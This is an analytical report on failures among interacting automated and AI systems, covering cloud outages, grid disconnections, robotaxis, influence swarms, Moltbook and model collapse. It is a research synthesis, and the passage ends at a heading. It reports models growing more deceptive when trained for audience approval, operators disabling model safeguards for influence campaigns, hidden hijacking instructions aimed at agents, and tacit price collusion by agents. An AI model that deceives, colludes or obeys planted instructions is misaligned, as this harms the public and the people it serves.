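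Few of these agents trade. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% of firms expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times coverage. Traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. They have an interest in that forecast, but it agrees with what firms told the regulators.

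The survey's count of firms can understate exposure, which depends on how much the agents do. The ten respondents with the most AI reported 43% of all the AI systems in the survey and 62% of the most important ones, according to Lewis Silkin, so a change of policy at a few large firms could matter more than one at fifty small ones. The survey also covers only British firms that chose to answer, and the mix of respondents has changed since the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which reported that 75% of firms used AI. The rise from 75% to 86% may therefore partly reflect who took part.

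The firms also depend on a small number of model developers. Three companies accounted for 54% of the relationships firms reported with AI model providers. This concentration could encourage herding, though the number of providers is an imperfect measure of that risk. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies made almost as many errors in common as models from the same company. If the same holds for trading decisions, persuading firms to spread their business among more providers would reduce herding less than one might hope.

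Older trading programs are a larger gap. A high-frequency trading program is also an agent by the definition used here, but the firms in the survey were probably thinking of newer systems built on language models when they reported their agents. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that machine-learning algorithms already account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other large markets. Figures of that size often refer to automated trading of every kind, so programs that learn may account for much less. But markets are already heavily exposed to interactions between programs, and would remain so even if no bank ever let a language model place an order.

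Some of this older automation amplified price falls in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), published in late November, gives the example of leveraged exchange-traded funds in South Korea. These funds promise investors a multiple of the market's daily return. A fund that promises double might have $100 million of investors' money and $200 million invested in shares. If the market falls by 10%, the shares are worth $180 million and the investors' money falls to $80 million. To keep its promise the next day, the fund can hold only $160 million in shares, so it must sell $20 million after the price has already dropped. Every fund with the same promise has to sell on the same day, which pushes the price down further.

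The committee found that such sales had amplified the falls in Korea, and that hedge funds had amplified falls in American technology shares when they cut their borrowing, though little of the damage spread to other markets. It separately mentions that recent incidents show how hard it is to control groups of interacting AI agents, but its summary links these incidents to cyber and operational risks, not to the price falls. A more capable agent would not necessarily have helped in Korea, because if it had managed one of these funds under the same promise to investors, it would also have had to sell.

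## What happens when automated systems share infrastructure?

Trading programs affect one another through prices. Other automated systems do so because they share computers, power lines or streets. Most documented failures involving shared infrastructure come from automation that follows fixed rules, so they are good evidence of the effects of tight coupling but not yet of what learning adds.

In three of the best-documented cases, a precaution caused much of the trouble. Each precaution made sense for a single system and did harm only when many systems took it at once or when it interacted with another system's precaution.

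### Two programs that undid each other's work

Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in Northern Virginia disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the disruption began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in DNS, a directory that returns the numeric addresses of working servers. The right addresses keep changing, so a program called the Planner regularly writes a new list, and a program called the Enactor puts the list into the directory. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night, two copies collided:

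1. The first Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use. It then ran into unusual delays while it was still updating the directory.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer lists, and the second Enactor put one of the newest into the directory.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new list with its old one. Its check was by now out of date, and it did not check again.
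4. The second Enactor, tidying up after its own update, deleted the old list because it was many versions behind. DynamoDB's entry was now empty, and the directory was in a state that no Enactor could repair.

The failure required both the first Enactor's delay and the second Enactor's clean-up. Without the clean-up, the directory would have held an outdated list for a while, but most of the addresses on it would probably have worked. The clean-up would have deleted only unused lists if the first Enactor had not been delayed. The two Enactors had the same code and the same goal, so this is a clear case of miscoordination.

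Engineers repaired the directory by hand, and customers could reach the database again by 2:40 am Pacific time, less than three hours after the start. But the whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, so roughly 80% of it came after the original fault was fixed.

One reason was a queue in a separate program that manages AWS's physical servers. The program uses DynamoDB to renew a kind of lease on each server every few minutes, and many leases ran out while the database was down. When the database came back, the program tried to renew them all, but the attempts expired before it could complete them, and each expired attempt added another to the queue. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that such a program handles 100 requests a minute and a request expires after ten minutes. It would clear a queue of 500 in five minutes, but in a queue of 5,000, most requests would expire before the program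 reached them, and their replacements would join the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers solved it by limiting new work and restarting some machines.

Another precaution, an automatic health check, then made things worse. New servers were starting up before their network connections worked, so the check marked them as broken and removed them from service, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health check, which led to the automatic removal of more capacity, some of it healthy. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic removal.

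Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers could not start new ones for hours. People who phoned companies that use AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. For about an hour and a half, some customers worldwide could not query their data, because a defect made one service send its identity checks to Northern Virginia. AWS gives no estimate of the total cost.

### Data centres that leave the grid together

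Northern Virginia also has the world's largest concentration of data centres, which have disconnected from the power grid simultaneously several times. The *Incident Review* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reconstructs one such event, on 10 July 2024.

At about 7 pm, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line. Many faults on such lines disappear by themselves, so automatic equipment switched the line back on several times. This fault persisted, and the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted at most 66 milliseconds but reduced the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal.

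Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers from such dips. Many also count the dips, and if the controls detect three within a minute, they typically move the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at that point. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, most of which did not return for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of data centres involved at 60, while *A New Threat to Power Grids* (Blunt and Hiller, 2026) puts it at about 70.

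Power stations were suddenly producing more electricity than customers were using, which raises both voltage and frequency. The frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. NERC reports no serious consequences, so this was a near miss.

Two reasonable rules had interacted. If the grid's equipment had waited more than a minute between rounds of attempts, three dips would never have occurred within one minute, and a counter with the typical setting would not have reached its limit. But the people who chose the timing of the attempts presumably didn't know how data centres count dips.

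A data centre's owner has little reason to choose a less sensitive setting. Disconnecting from the grid early protects the owner's computers, while the risk to the grid falls on everybody connected to it. Early disconnection is also harmless if only one site does it.

A similar event followed on 17 February 2025, when a malfunctioning power line caused roughly 40 data centres to switch to backup power, according to Blunt and Hiller. PJM, which operates the grid in a region that includes Virginia, estimates that demand on the grid fell by about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer put the drop at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. On 22 July 2026, demand fell by about 3,800 MW at once, the largest such loss PJM has experienced.

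The event of 2026 also included a small cascade. When a line failed at 7:56 am, 2,970 MW of data-centre load switched to backup power. According to PJM, this raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid about a minute later. (The two waves add up to slightly more than PJM's total.) On that account, each megawatt in the first wave triggered an average of 0.37 megawatts in the second. This branching ratio is well below one, and there was no third wave. The true ratio may be lower, because some sites in the second wave may have reacted to new voltage dips rather than to the rise. The preliminary timeline in Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026) shows that the grid's equipment tried the broken line twice more in the 15 seconds before that wave.

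Again, the grid had no serious problems, and the load returned within 30 minutes. But the loss could be larger. According to the same presentation, the two biggest clusters of data centres in Northern Virginia can draw up to about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW, although perhaps not at the same time. These figures and the three events suggest that the severity of such a failure grows with exposure, even if the controls don't change. Three events are too few to show whether the failures are also becoming more frequent.

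### Robotaxis that all ask for help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, said in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm.

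Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company added these checks out of caution when its service was young, and that they had worked in smaller outages. During that Saturday's outage, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But from about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

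The change from normal service to gridlock can be abrupt. Suppose the remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, the cars get quick answers. If 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes. Cars normally run into confusing situations at different times, so a fairly small staff can serve a large fleet, but a blackout confuses many cars at once.

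Some robotaxis also blocked others, as seen in images cited by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Staff might then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car as independent.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, but this total overstates the problem because it includes stops in ordinary traffic and in jams that the power cut would have caused anyway. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 separate incidents with driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This is an undercount, because city staff were too busy with more urgent work to report every incident. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transport vehicle for 41. Emergency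 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since each car did roughly what its designers wanted. The cars rely heavily on machine learning, but the failure came from a fixed rule about when they should ask a person and the limited number of people available to answer.

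By the end of January, Waymo had added an alert for surges in such requests and a way to tell its cars when an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. AWS had switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. Both companies could act quickly because they owned all the systems involved. In Virginia, the utility and the owners of dozens of data centres would all have to agree on new settings. NERC published its review in January 2025, and similar events followed almost six weeks later and again in 2026. An American regulator has ordered NERC to submit the first binding standards for data centres by the end of 2026, but PJM doesn't expect rules on how well data centres must tolerate voltage dips until 2027.

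Three cases can't establish a general rule, but it makes sense that failures between systems with different owners would be harder to stop. PJM's history supports this. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect during minor disturbances for much the same reason. In 2019, PJM and its members agreed on only voluntary guidelines for those plants, and the lesson was not applied to data centres.

### Many customers of one provider

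Systems that never interact can still fail together if they depend on the same supplier. Just after 7 am on 20 October 2026, Google Cloud's services failed in one of its three London zones. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* reports that the outage lasted about eight hours and that Google blamed a "power event". Customers of the online bank Revolut could not pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours. The outage also disrupted the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales.

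Users of Lloyds, HSBC and Royal Mail also reported problems, although The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026) reported that a link to Google had not been confirmed in every case. Such an outage can also affect apps in other countries if they rely on servers in London, according to Associated Press' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026).

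The Bank of England cites this Google outage and a recent one at Microsoft, which it does not describe, as examples of how a single provider can disrupt many firms at once. From what Google has said so far, its outage was a correlated failure but not a multi-agent failure, since nothing suggests that interactions between customers' systems caused it. It still matters for the forecast because AI agents add to this kind of dependence. An agent stops working if either its cloud provider or the company that supplies its model fails.

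These may be the same company. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which large cloud providers offer ready-made AI that other businesses build into their own products. Nobody in the chain has a complete picture of how the whole system works, and some risks arise only from the way the parts interact, so they may not appear until a customer is already using the product. (Microsoft, itself a large cloud provider, funded the research.)

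A customer may therefore have less of a backup than it thinks. After the Google outage, the head of a payments company asked in ITPro's article how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main supplier. British regulators will soon require firms to report such dependencies, which should make that question easier to answer.

Even a truly separate backup can fail if everyone switches to it at once. Suppose three companies each run the models behind 1,000 agents, and each has room for 1,300. If one company fails and its agents divide evenly between the other two, each of those has to serve 1,500 and may fail too. Each customer's backup plan was sensible on its own, but it worked only if few others used theirs at the same time. More capable agents could make this worse by detecting the failure and switching within seconds, or could help by postponing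 work that isn't urgent.

### What learning agents could change

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, explore what learning agents might do to infrastructure. Their study for the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS includes a scenario about a smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents buy and sell power. It is a reasoned account of what could go wrong, not evidence that it has. It covers four patterns:

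- Trading agents herd, which makes prices volatile.
- Agents keep energy prices high through tacit collusion.
- Agents of different kinds interact in such a way that the market becomes chaotic.
- Agents develop a way to communicate that nobody designed.

Herding could destabilize such a market. Suppose home batteries can charge at 2 am or 3 am, and the hour with less demand is cheaper. On the first night, demand is 400 MW higher at 2 am. Each battery's agent moves a little of its charging to whichever hour was cheaper the night before.

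If 10,000 agents together move 100 MW of charging, the difference in demand between the two hours falls from 400 MW to 200 MW and keeps halving every night. If 20,000 agents move 200 MW, the difference disappears after one night. If 50,000 agents follow the same rule, they move 500 MW, which leaves demand 600 MW higher at 3 am. The next night they overshoot in the other direction by 900 MW, and the swings grow until there is no more charging to move.

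The first agents therefore make the grid more stable, but adding more of the same kind makes it less stable, much as in Manheim's threshold model.

Learning could help, because an agent that noticed it always charged at the expensive hour would have a reason to react less strongly or to choose its hour at random. But the other agents would be learning too, so the pattern it had learned from would keep changing. Greater variety among the agents would reduce herding, because they would not all move at once. It would not necessarily prevent the chaotic market in the third pattern, which arises among agents that already differ.

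The second pattern is the kind of collusion that Q-learning programs have shown in simulated shops. It seems likely in electricity markets, because the same few producers often bid against each other every day and customers can't easily wait for a better price. But regulators watch these markets closely, so they may be better able than most shoppers to notice it.

Darius and colleagues say research on these risks is only just beginning. Until there is more of it, we can at least ask how the three real cases would have gone if the systems had been learning instead of following fixed rules.

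In Virginia, a learning controller might have learned that very short dips are harmless and stayed connected. Controllers that learned separately might also have reacted at slightly different moments, which would have spread out the loss. But if the owners had all bought the same trained controller, it might have reacted the same way everywhere, much as the counters did.

Learning would not necessarily have prevented the collision at AWS. The first Enactor acted on information that had been correct when it checked, and a more capable agent can make the same mistake if it doesn't check again before acting. AI agents that operate live software could also undo each other's work because they have different jobs. For example, an agent assigned to save money might shut down servers that look idle, while an agent responsible for reliability keeps restarting them as a reserve. Unless the two could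 communicate, neither could determine why its work was being reversed.

Learning would probably make the cause of a failure harder to find. NERC discovered the counting rule by talking to data-centre owners, who told it that the usual limit was three dips in a minute. An owner whose controller had learned its behaviour from data might not know such a number, and there might not be one. NERC also wants grid companies to require models of how large sites respond to disturbances, so that they can simulate faults in advance. Such a model works for a controller that stays the same, but if the controller keeps learning, the grid company has to know about each important change and get a new model after it.

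## What happens when AI systems write, rank and read the same media?

AI systems also affect one another through text and images. Harm there is harder to measure than in a market crash or a power failure, where investigators can study records of prices and voltages. It can also build up for months before anyone looks for a cause.

These systems form a loop with four steps. A language model writes a post, a review or a news article. A ranking system, such as the program that orders a social media feed, shows the text to more people if it holds readers' attention. Other AI systems read and summarize it in search results or chat answers. Developers then train new models on text from the web, including text that older models wrote.

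When AI systems write, rank and read the same media, false or repetitive material can spread even if every program works as designed. A ranking system measures attention rather than accuracy. A program that summarizes ten articles may not detect that all ten copy one source, and a developer can't reliably tell whether a person wrote a page. Most of the research covers writing, ranking or reading separately.

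### Writing for an audience's approval

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether language models become less honest when they are trained to win over an audience. The study used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for a political candidate and posting about the news. The products, candidates and news articles were real.

For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personas, who each commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. They compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task and had GPT-4o check the messages for false claims and other problems. They had explicitly told the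 models to stay truthful.

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of the comparisons. For sales and votes, the abstract pairs the gain from one training run with the increase in deception from another. In the table, both figures come from the same run, always one that used text feedback.

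| Task and model | Comparisons won by the trained model | False claims before training (share of messages) | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

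False claims increased in five of the six cases, and most sharply where the model gained the most readers. But Llama gained readers on social media while making fewer false claims, so a model can win an audience without making more of them. Some of the changes were also tiny, such as the rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches from about 9 to 13 in 1,024.

The results depend on who the simulated readers are. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers defined by age, education and income instead of a biography. Averaged over both models and both training methods, the increase in disinformation fell from 25% to zero for elections and from 71% to 9% on social media. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric became more common with both kinds of reader, so those findings are more robust.

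The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for sales. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's product description 56.2% of the time, almost exactly as often as the simulated readers did. El and Zou didn't test whether people would keep buying from a seller that had misled them.

El and Zou's experiment shows a pressure towards deception, but not how far it would go. The "race to the bottom" they warn of would require rivals that respond to each other over many rounds, but their models went through one round of training and competed only against versions of themselves. A seller that loses customers to a less honest rival has a reason to train its model the same way, which makes this one of the selection pressures that Hammond and colleagues list as a risk factor. Developers can remove some of the temptation by blocking such training. OpenAI's system rejected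 El and Zou's attempt to train an OpenAI model on election messages, though they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Ranking systems that learn from what they show

A ranking system learns from what people click on, but people can only click on what it shows them. A small initial preference in the system can therefore grow with each round of retraining. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of research on this problem, cites a study in which learning from AI-generated content strengthened source bias. Source bias is a tendency to rank AI-written text above equally relevant human text.

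Growth in the share of AI posts can be hard to notice. If 10% of the posts in a feed come from AI, and each round of retraining multiplies the odds of seeing an AI post rather than a human one by 1.2, AI posts will make up about 41% of the feed after ten rounds and about 81% after twenty. Yet no single round changes the share by more than five percentage points, so someone who compares each version only with the previous one might never notice a problem.

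The review found that researchers test most remedies for bias on a single round of training. In simulations with many rounds, some remedies worked at first but later failed.

AI-written reviews could also weaken the ranking system by giving it less information about what each buyer likes. If many buyers use the same model to polish their reviews, the reviews may become more alike in tone and detail. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) raises this concern and notes that platforms also generate reviews to train their systems. The long-term evidence is thin, especially for newer recommenders that generate a code for the next item instead of scoring items one by one. In June 2026, *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) said that researchers had not yet studied how such systems affect the variety of content over repeated rounds, and used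 a simulation to begin studying it.

### Fake crowds

People can also exploit a ranking system on purpose. In mid-2023, researchers found a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts, which they named fox8, that promoted cryptocurrency scams with AI-written posts. The accounts held realistic conversations and shared each other's posts, which made the posts look popular, so Twitter's ranking system showed them to more people. Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), written by one of the researchers, says they discovered the network only because its operators had forgotten to remove posts in which ChatGPT refused an instruction. The researchers' own bot-detection software couldn't distinguish the accounts from human ones.

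In Manheim's terms, this is input spoofing, because the ranking system received false evidence about what people liked. It also took several agents, since one account could hardly have faked a lively discussion.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) expect more capable systems, which they call malicious AI swarms. They define a swarm as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human supervision and can work across platforms.

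The main worry is false consensus. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to believe it. A thousand accounts run by one operator provide about as much information as one opinion, and far less than a thousand independent opinions would, because their posts are almost perfectly correlated. Readers assume the accounts are nearly independent.

Schroeder and colleagues present such harms as conditional forecasts. They expect swarms to do the most damage where platforms reward engagement and don't check who is posting, and they think a return to trusted news outlets could limit the damage. The older cases they cite are less alarming. In Russia's human-run Twitter campaign around the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

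In January 2026, UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy* still described full-scale swarms as theoretical. That September, the New York Times, relying mainly on anonymous sources, reported campaigns that came much closer to such swarms. The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, a shortened version of the story, says that hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The agents ran on Chinese open models, and in most cases their operators had switched off the safeguards. American officials and security researchers traced some of the campaigns to the Chinese and Iranian states and two others to private Israeli companies.

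One of the companies, IntelEye, said it was only testing how people could misuse such models. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*, IntelEye's co-founder said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that about 1,000 of them worked, and that the agents' comments were not very successful.

JNS's *Meta removes 35 accounts of Iranian-linked network targeting US users* describes accounts that posed as Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread anti-Republican content to more than 79,000 followers. This may be the same Iranian campaign that the New York Times covered, since its story describes the same tactics and nearly 80,000 followers, but neither report says so. Listing them as separate incidents could therefore count one campaign twice. Meta said that only some of the network's content was AI-generated.

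Even after these reports, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence campaigns at scale. It expects campaigns combining people and AI to come first. The September cases fit that description fairly well, because people chose the goals and the models even if agents did most of the daily work.

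The campaigns that reached furthest relied on older methods of deception. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one event prompted a response from a member of the European Parliament. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), these operators used AI mostly to write reports for their superiors.

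The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but its social media comments got little engagement. OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-level Breakout Scale. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that the Russian operation received a 5, the Iranian articles a 4 and the Iranian comments a 2.

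So far, large numbers of fake accounts seem to have achieved less than a few well-placed articles. However, OpenAI can study only operators who use its products, so it largely misses agents that run on open models, like those in the September reports.

### A social network for agents

People are still the intended readers in the loop described so far, but Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026, was meant only for AI agents. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some appeared to found a religion, discuss their consciousness and call for the end of humanity, and their posts made headlines worldwide.

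In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how much of this the agents did by themselves. Most ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every few hours to look at the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while a person telling it to post would make the intervals less regular. He measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by the mean interval.

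Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (a value below 0.5), 54.8% as human-influenced (a value above 1), and the rest as ambiguous. None of the six viral phenomena he traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

A security breach that shut Moltbook down for about 44 hours allowed a test of the method, because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. That makes sense if people were paying close attention to those accounts. But two other possible signs of human influence, the type of content and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account, had no significant association with timing. Li takes this to mean that the three signs measure different things. It could also mean that at least one of them is a poor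 measure of human influence.

The method probably also misses some autonomous agents. If an agent posts with probability q each time it wakes, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − q). An agent that posts half the time would have a value of about 0.71 and count as ambiguous, even if no person intervened. To get below 0.5, it would have to post more than three quarters of the time. The true autonomous share could therefore be well above 15.3%. This effect can't push the value above 1, though, so it doesn't explain the irregular majority.

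Other researchers disagree about how much people contributed to the activity they observed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an AI agent, with no people involved, whereas *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says public data alone can't settle how much people contributed. The number of registered agents doesn't settle it either. Security researchers found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed at the time.

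There was little conversation, whoever wrote the posts. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post and only 6.2% to another comment. Each comment therefore drew about 0.06 further comments on average, a branching ratio far below one, so discussions died out almost at once. Copying was much more common, and Li cites an earlier finding that about a third of all messages duplicated viral templates. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

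Moltbook is better evidence of herding and manipulation than of a new kind of society. Four accounts that posted within a second of each other produced 32% of all comments before the platform intervened and 0.5% afterward. Another study that Li cites found that 2.6% of the content contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the agents that read it. These instructions are particularly dangerous in a network like this because an agent that obeys one may pass it on. The 2.6% figure doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

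### Models that learn from other models

Text from any of these sources can end up in training data. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known warning about this in *Nature*, describing a decline they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next version on that text and repeated the process. Rare words and facts disappeared first. By the ninth version, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

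Errors can build up when each model learns from the previous one's output. Suppose the first model estimates average height from 100 real people, so its average is slightly off by chance. The second is fitted only to 100 invented heights scattered around that average, so it inherits the first model's error and adds its own. If each model adds the same amount of expected squared error, the tenth has ten times as much as the first. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) derives the same steady growth for regression, a standard method of prediction.

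The outcome changes if each model also learns from all the earlier data. The tenth batch then makes up only a tenth of the data, so its chance error counts for a tenth as much, and its squared error for a hundredth. The total squared error is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65. If the old data is discarded but more is generated each time, with twice as much for the second model and three times as much for the third, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

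| Number of models in the chain | Squared error with only the newest data | With only the newest data, but more each time | With all data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) proved that keeping old data limits the error in linear models, and *Context Collapse* (2026) extended the result to more general conditions. Keeping old data is also closer to what developers do, since they have no reason to delete good text when they gather more. Leading models have continued to improve since 2024, so a severe collapse has evidently not happened so far.

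Keeping real data doesn't remove systematic errors. The errors in the table come from chance, but models can also share a systematic mistake. If a tenth of the heights come from a model that makes everybody 5 cm too tall, the average will be 0.5 cm too high, and collecting more heights in the same proportions won't correct it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows that even a small share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is consistent with the more reassuring result, because an error can stay bounded without disappearing.

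Deliberate propaganda is a systematic mistake of this kind. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which publishes copies of the same articles on hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network appears to be aimed at programs that collect text for AI training. Keeping old data offers limited protection, because the copies accumulate too. The pattern of publication is good evidence of what the operators want, but not of whether any model has learned their stories.

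If several companies train on text that each other's models wrote, their models may also make more of the same mistakes, which would raise the error correlations that Kim, Hossain and others measured. The studies of model collapse don't test this, since they mostly follow one chain of models at a time.

### Slow harm with many possible causes

Harm in the media rarely begins as clearly as the flash crash of 2010 did. A false story can set off trading or withdrawals within minutes, but a change in what people believe may take years.

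Opinion polls are too imprecise to detect such slow changes early. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A campaign that moved opinion by 0.1 points a month would take two and a half years to move it three points. By then, other campaigns, real news and perhaps an election could also explain the change.

Investigators cannot rely on the people involved either. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they hadn't caused but could take credit for. Outside researchers have also lost much of their access to data. X ended free academic access in 2023, soon after the discovery of fox8, so a similar network there would now be harder to find.

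The damage is also hard to reverse. Exchanges could cancel the most extreme trades of the 2010 flash crash, but deleting a fake account does not undo its effect on people who have already read its posts. If false text has entered a training set, the developer may have to find and remove it, then retrain the model.

Most of the evidence on these failures comes from single studies that nobody has repeated with newer models. The closest thing to a trend is in influence campaigns, where people did most of the work in 2016, programs wrote the posts for fox8 in 2023, and agents also opened the accounts in 2026. This suggests exposure is growing, but it doesn't establish that the campaigns change more minds. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The Russian operation of October 2026 was the first OpenAI had rated as high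 as 5 in two and a half years of reports, but it succeeded mainly by deceiving schools and journalists, which propagandists could do long before language models.

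## How could failures in one field spread to others, and where could that lead?

Most of the failures described so far, such as the flash crash of 2010 and the data centres dropping off Virginia's grid, stayed within one field. San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 spread further. Waymo taxis stopped during it, and one of them held up an ambulance.

### Two stable fields can be unstable together

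A cascade tends to die out if its branching ratio, the average number of further failures each failure triggers, is below one, but measuring that ratio in one field at a time can be misleading. Suppose each banking failure triggers an average of 0.7 further failures in banking, and each online media failure triggers 0.7 in online media. Either field alone would then average about 3.3 failures per cascade. If each failure also triggers 0.2 failures in the other field, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the average cascade grows to 10 failures. With 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ratio is 1.1 and the cascade can keep growing. A banking regulator who counts only the failures that banks cause in other banks would measure 0.7 in all three cases.

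This requires influence in both directions. If each media failure triggers 0.4 failures in banking but banking failures trigger none in media, a cascade that starts in media averages about 7.8 failures before it ends. When both fields have the same internal ratio, the combined ratio is the internal ratio plus the square root of the product of the two crossing rates. For example, an internal ratio of 0.7 and crossing rates of 0.4 and 0.1 give 0.7 + √0.04, or 0.9. These numbers are invented, and there seem to be no published estimates of the real ones.

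### How a failure crosses over

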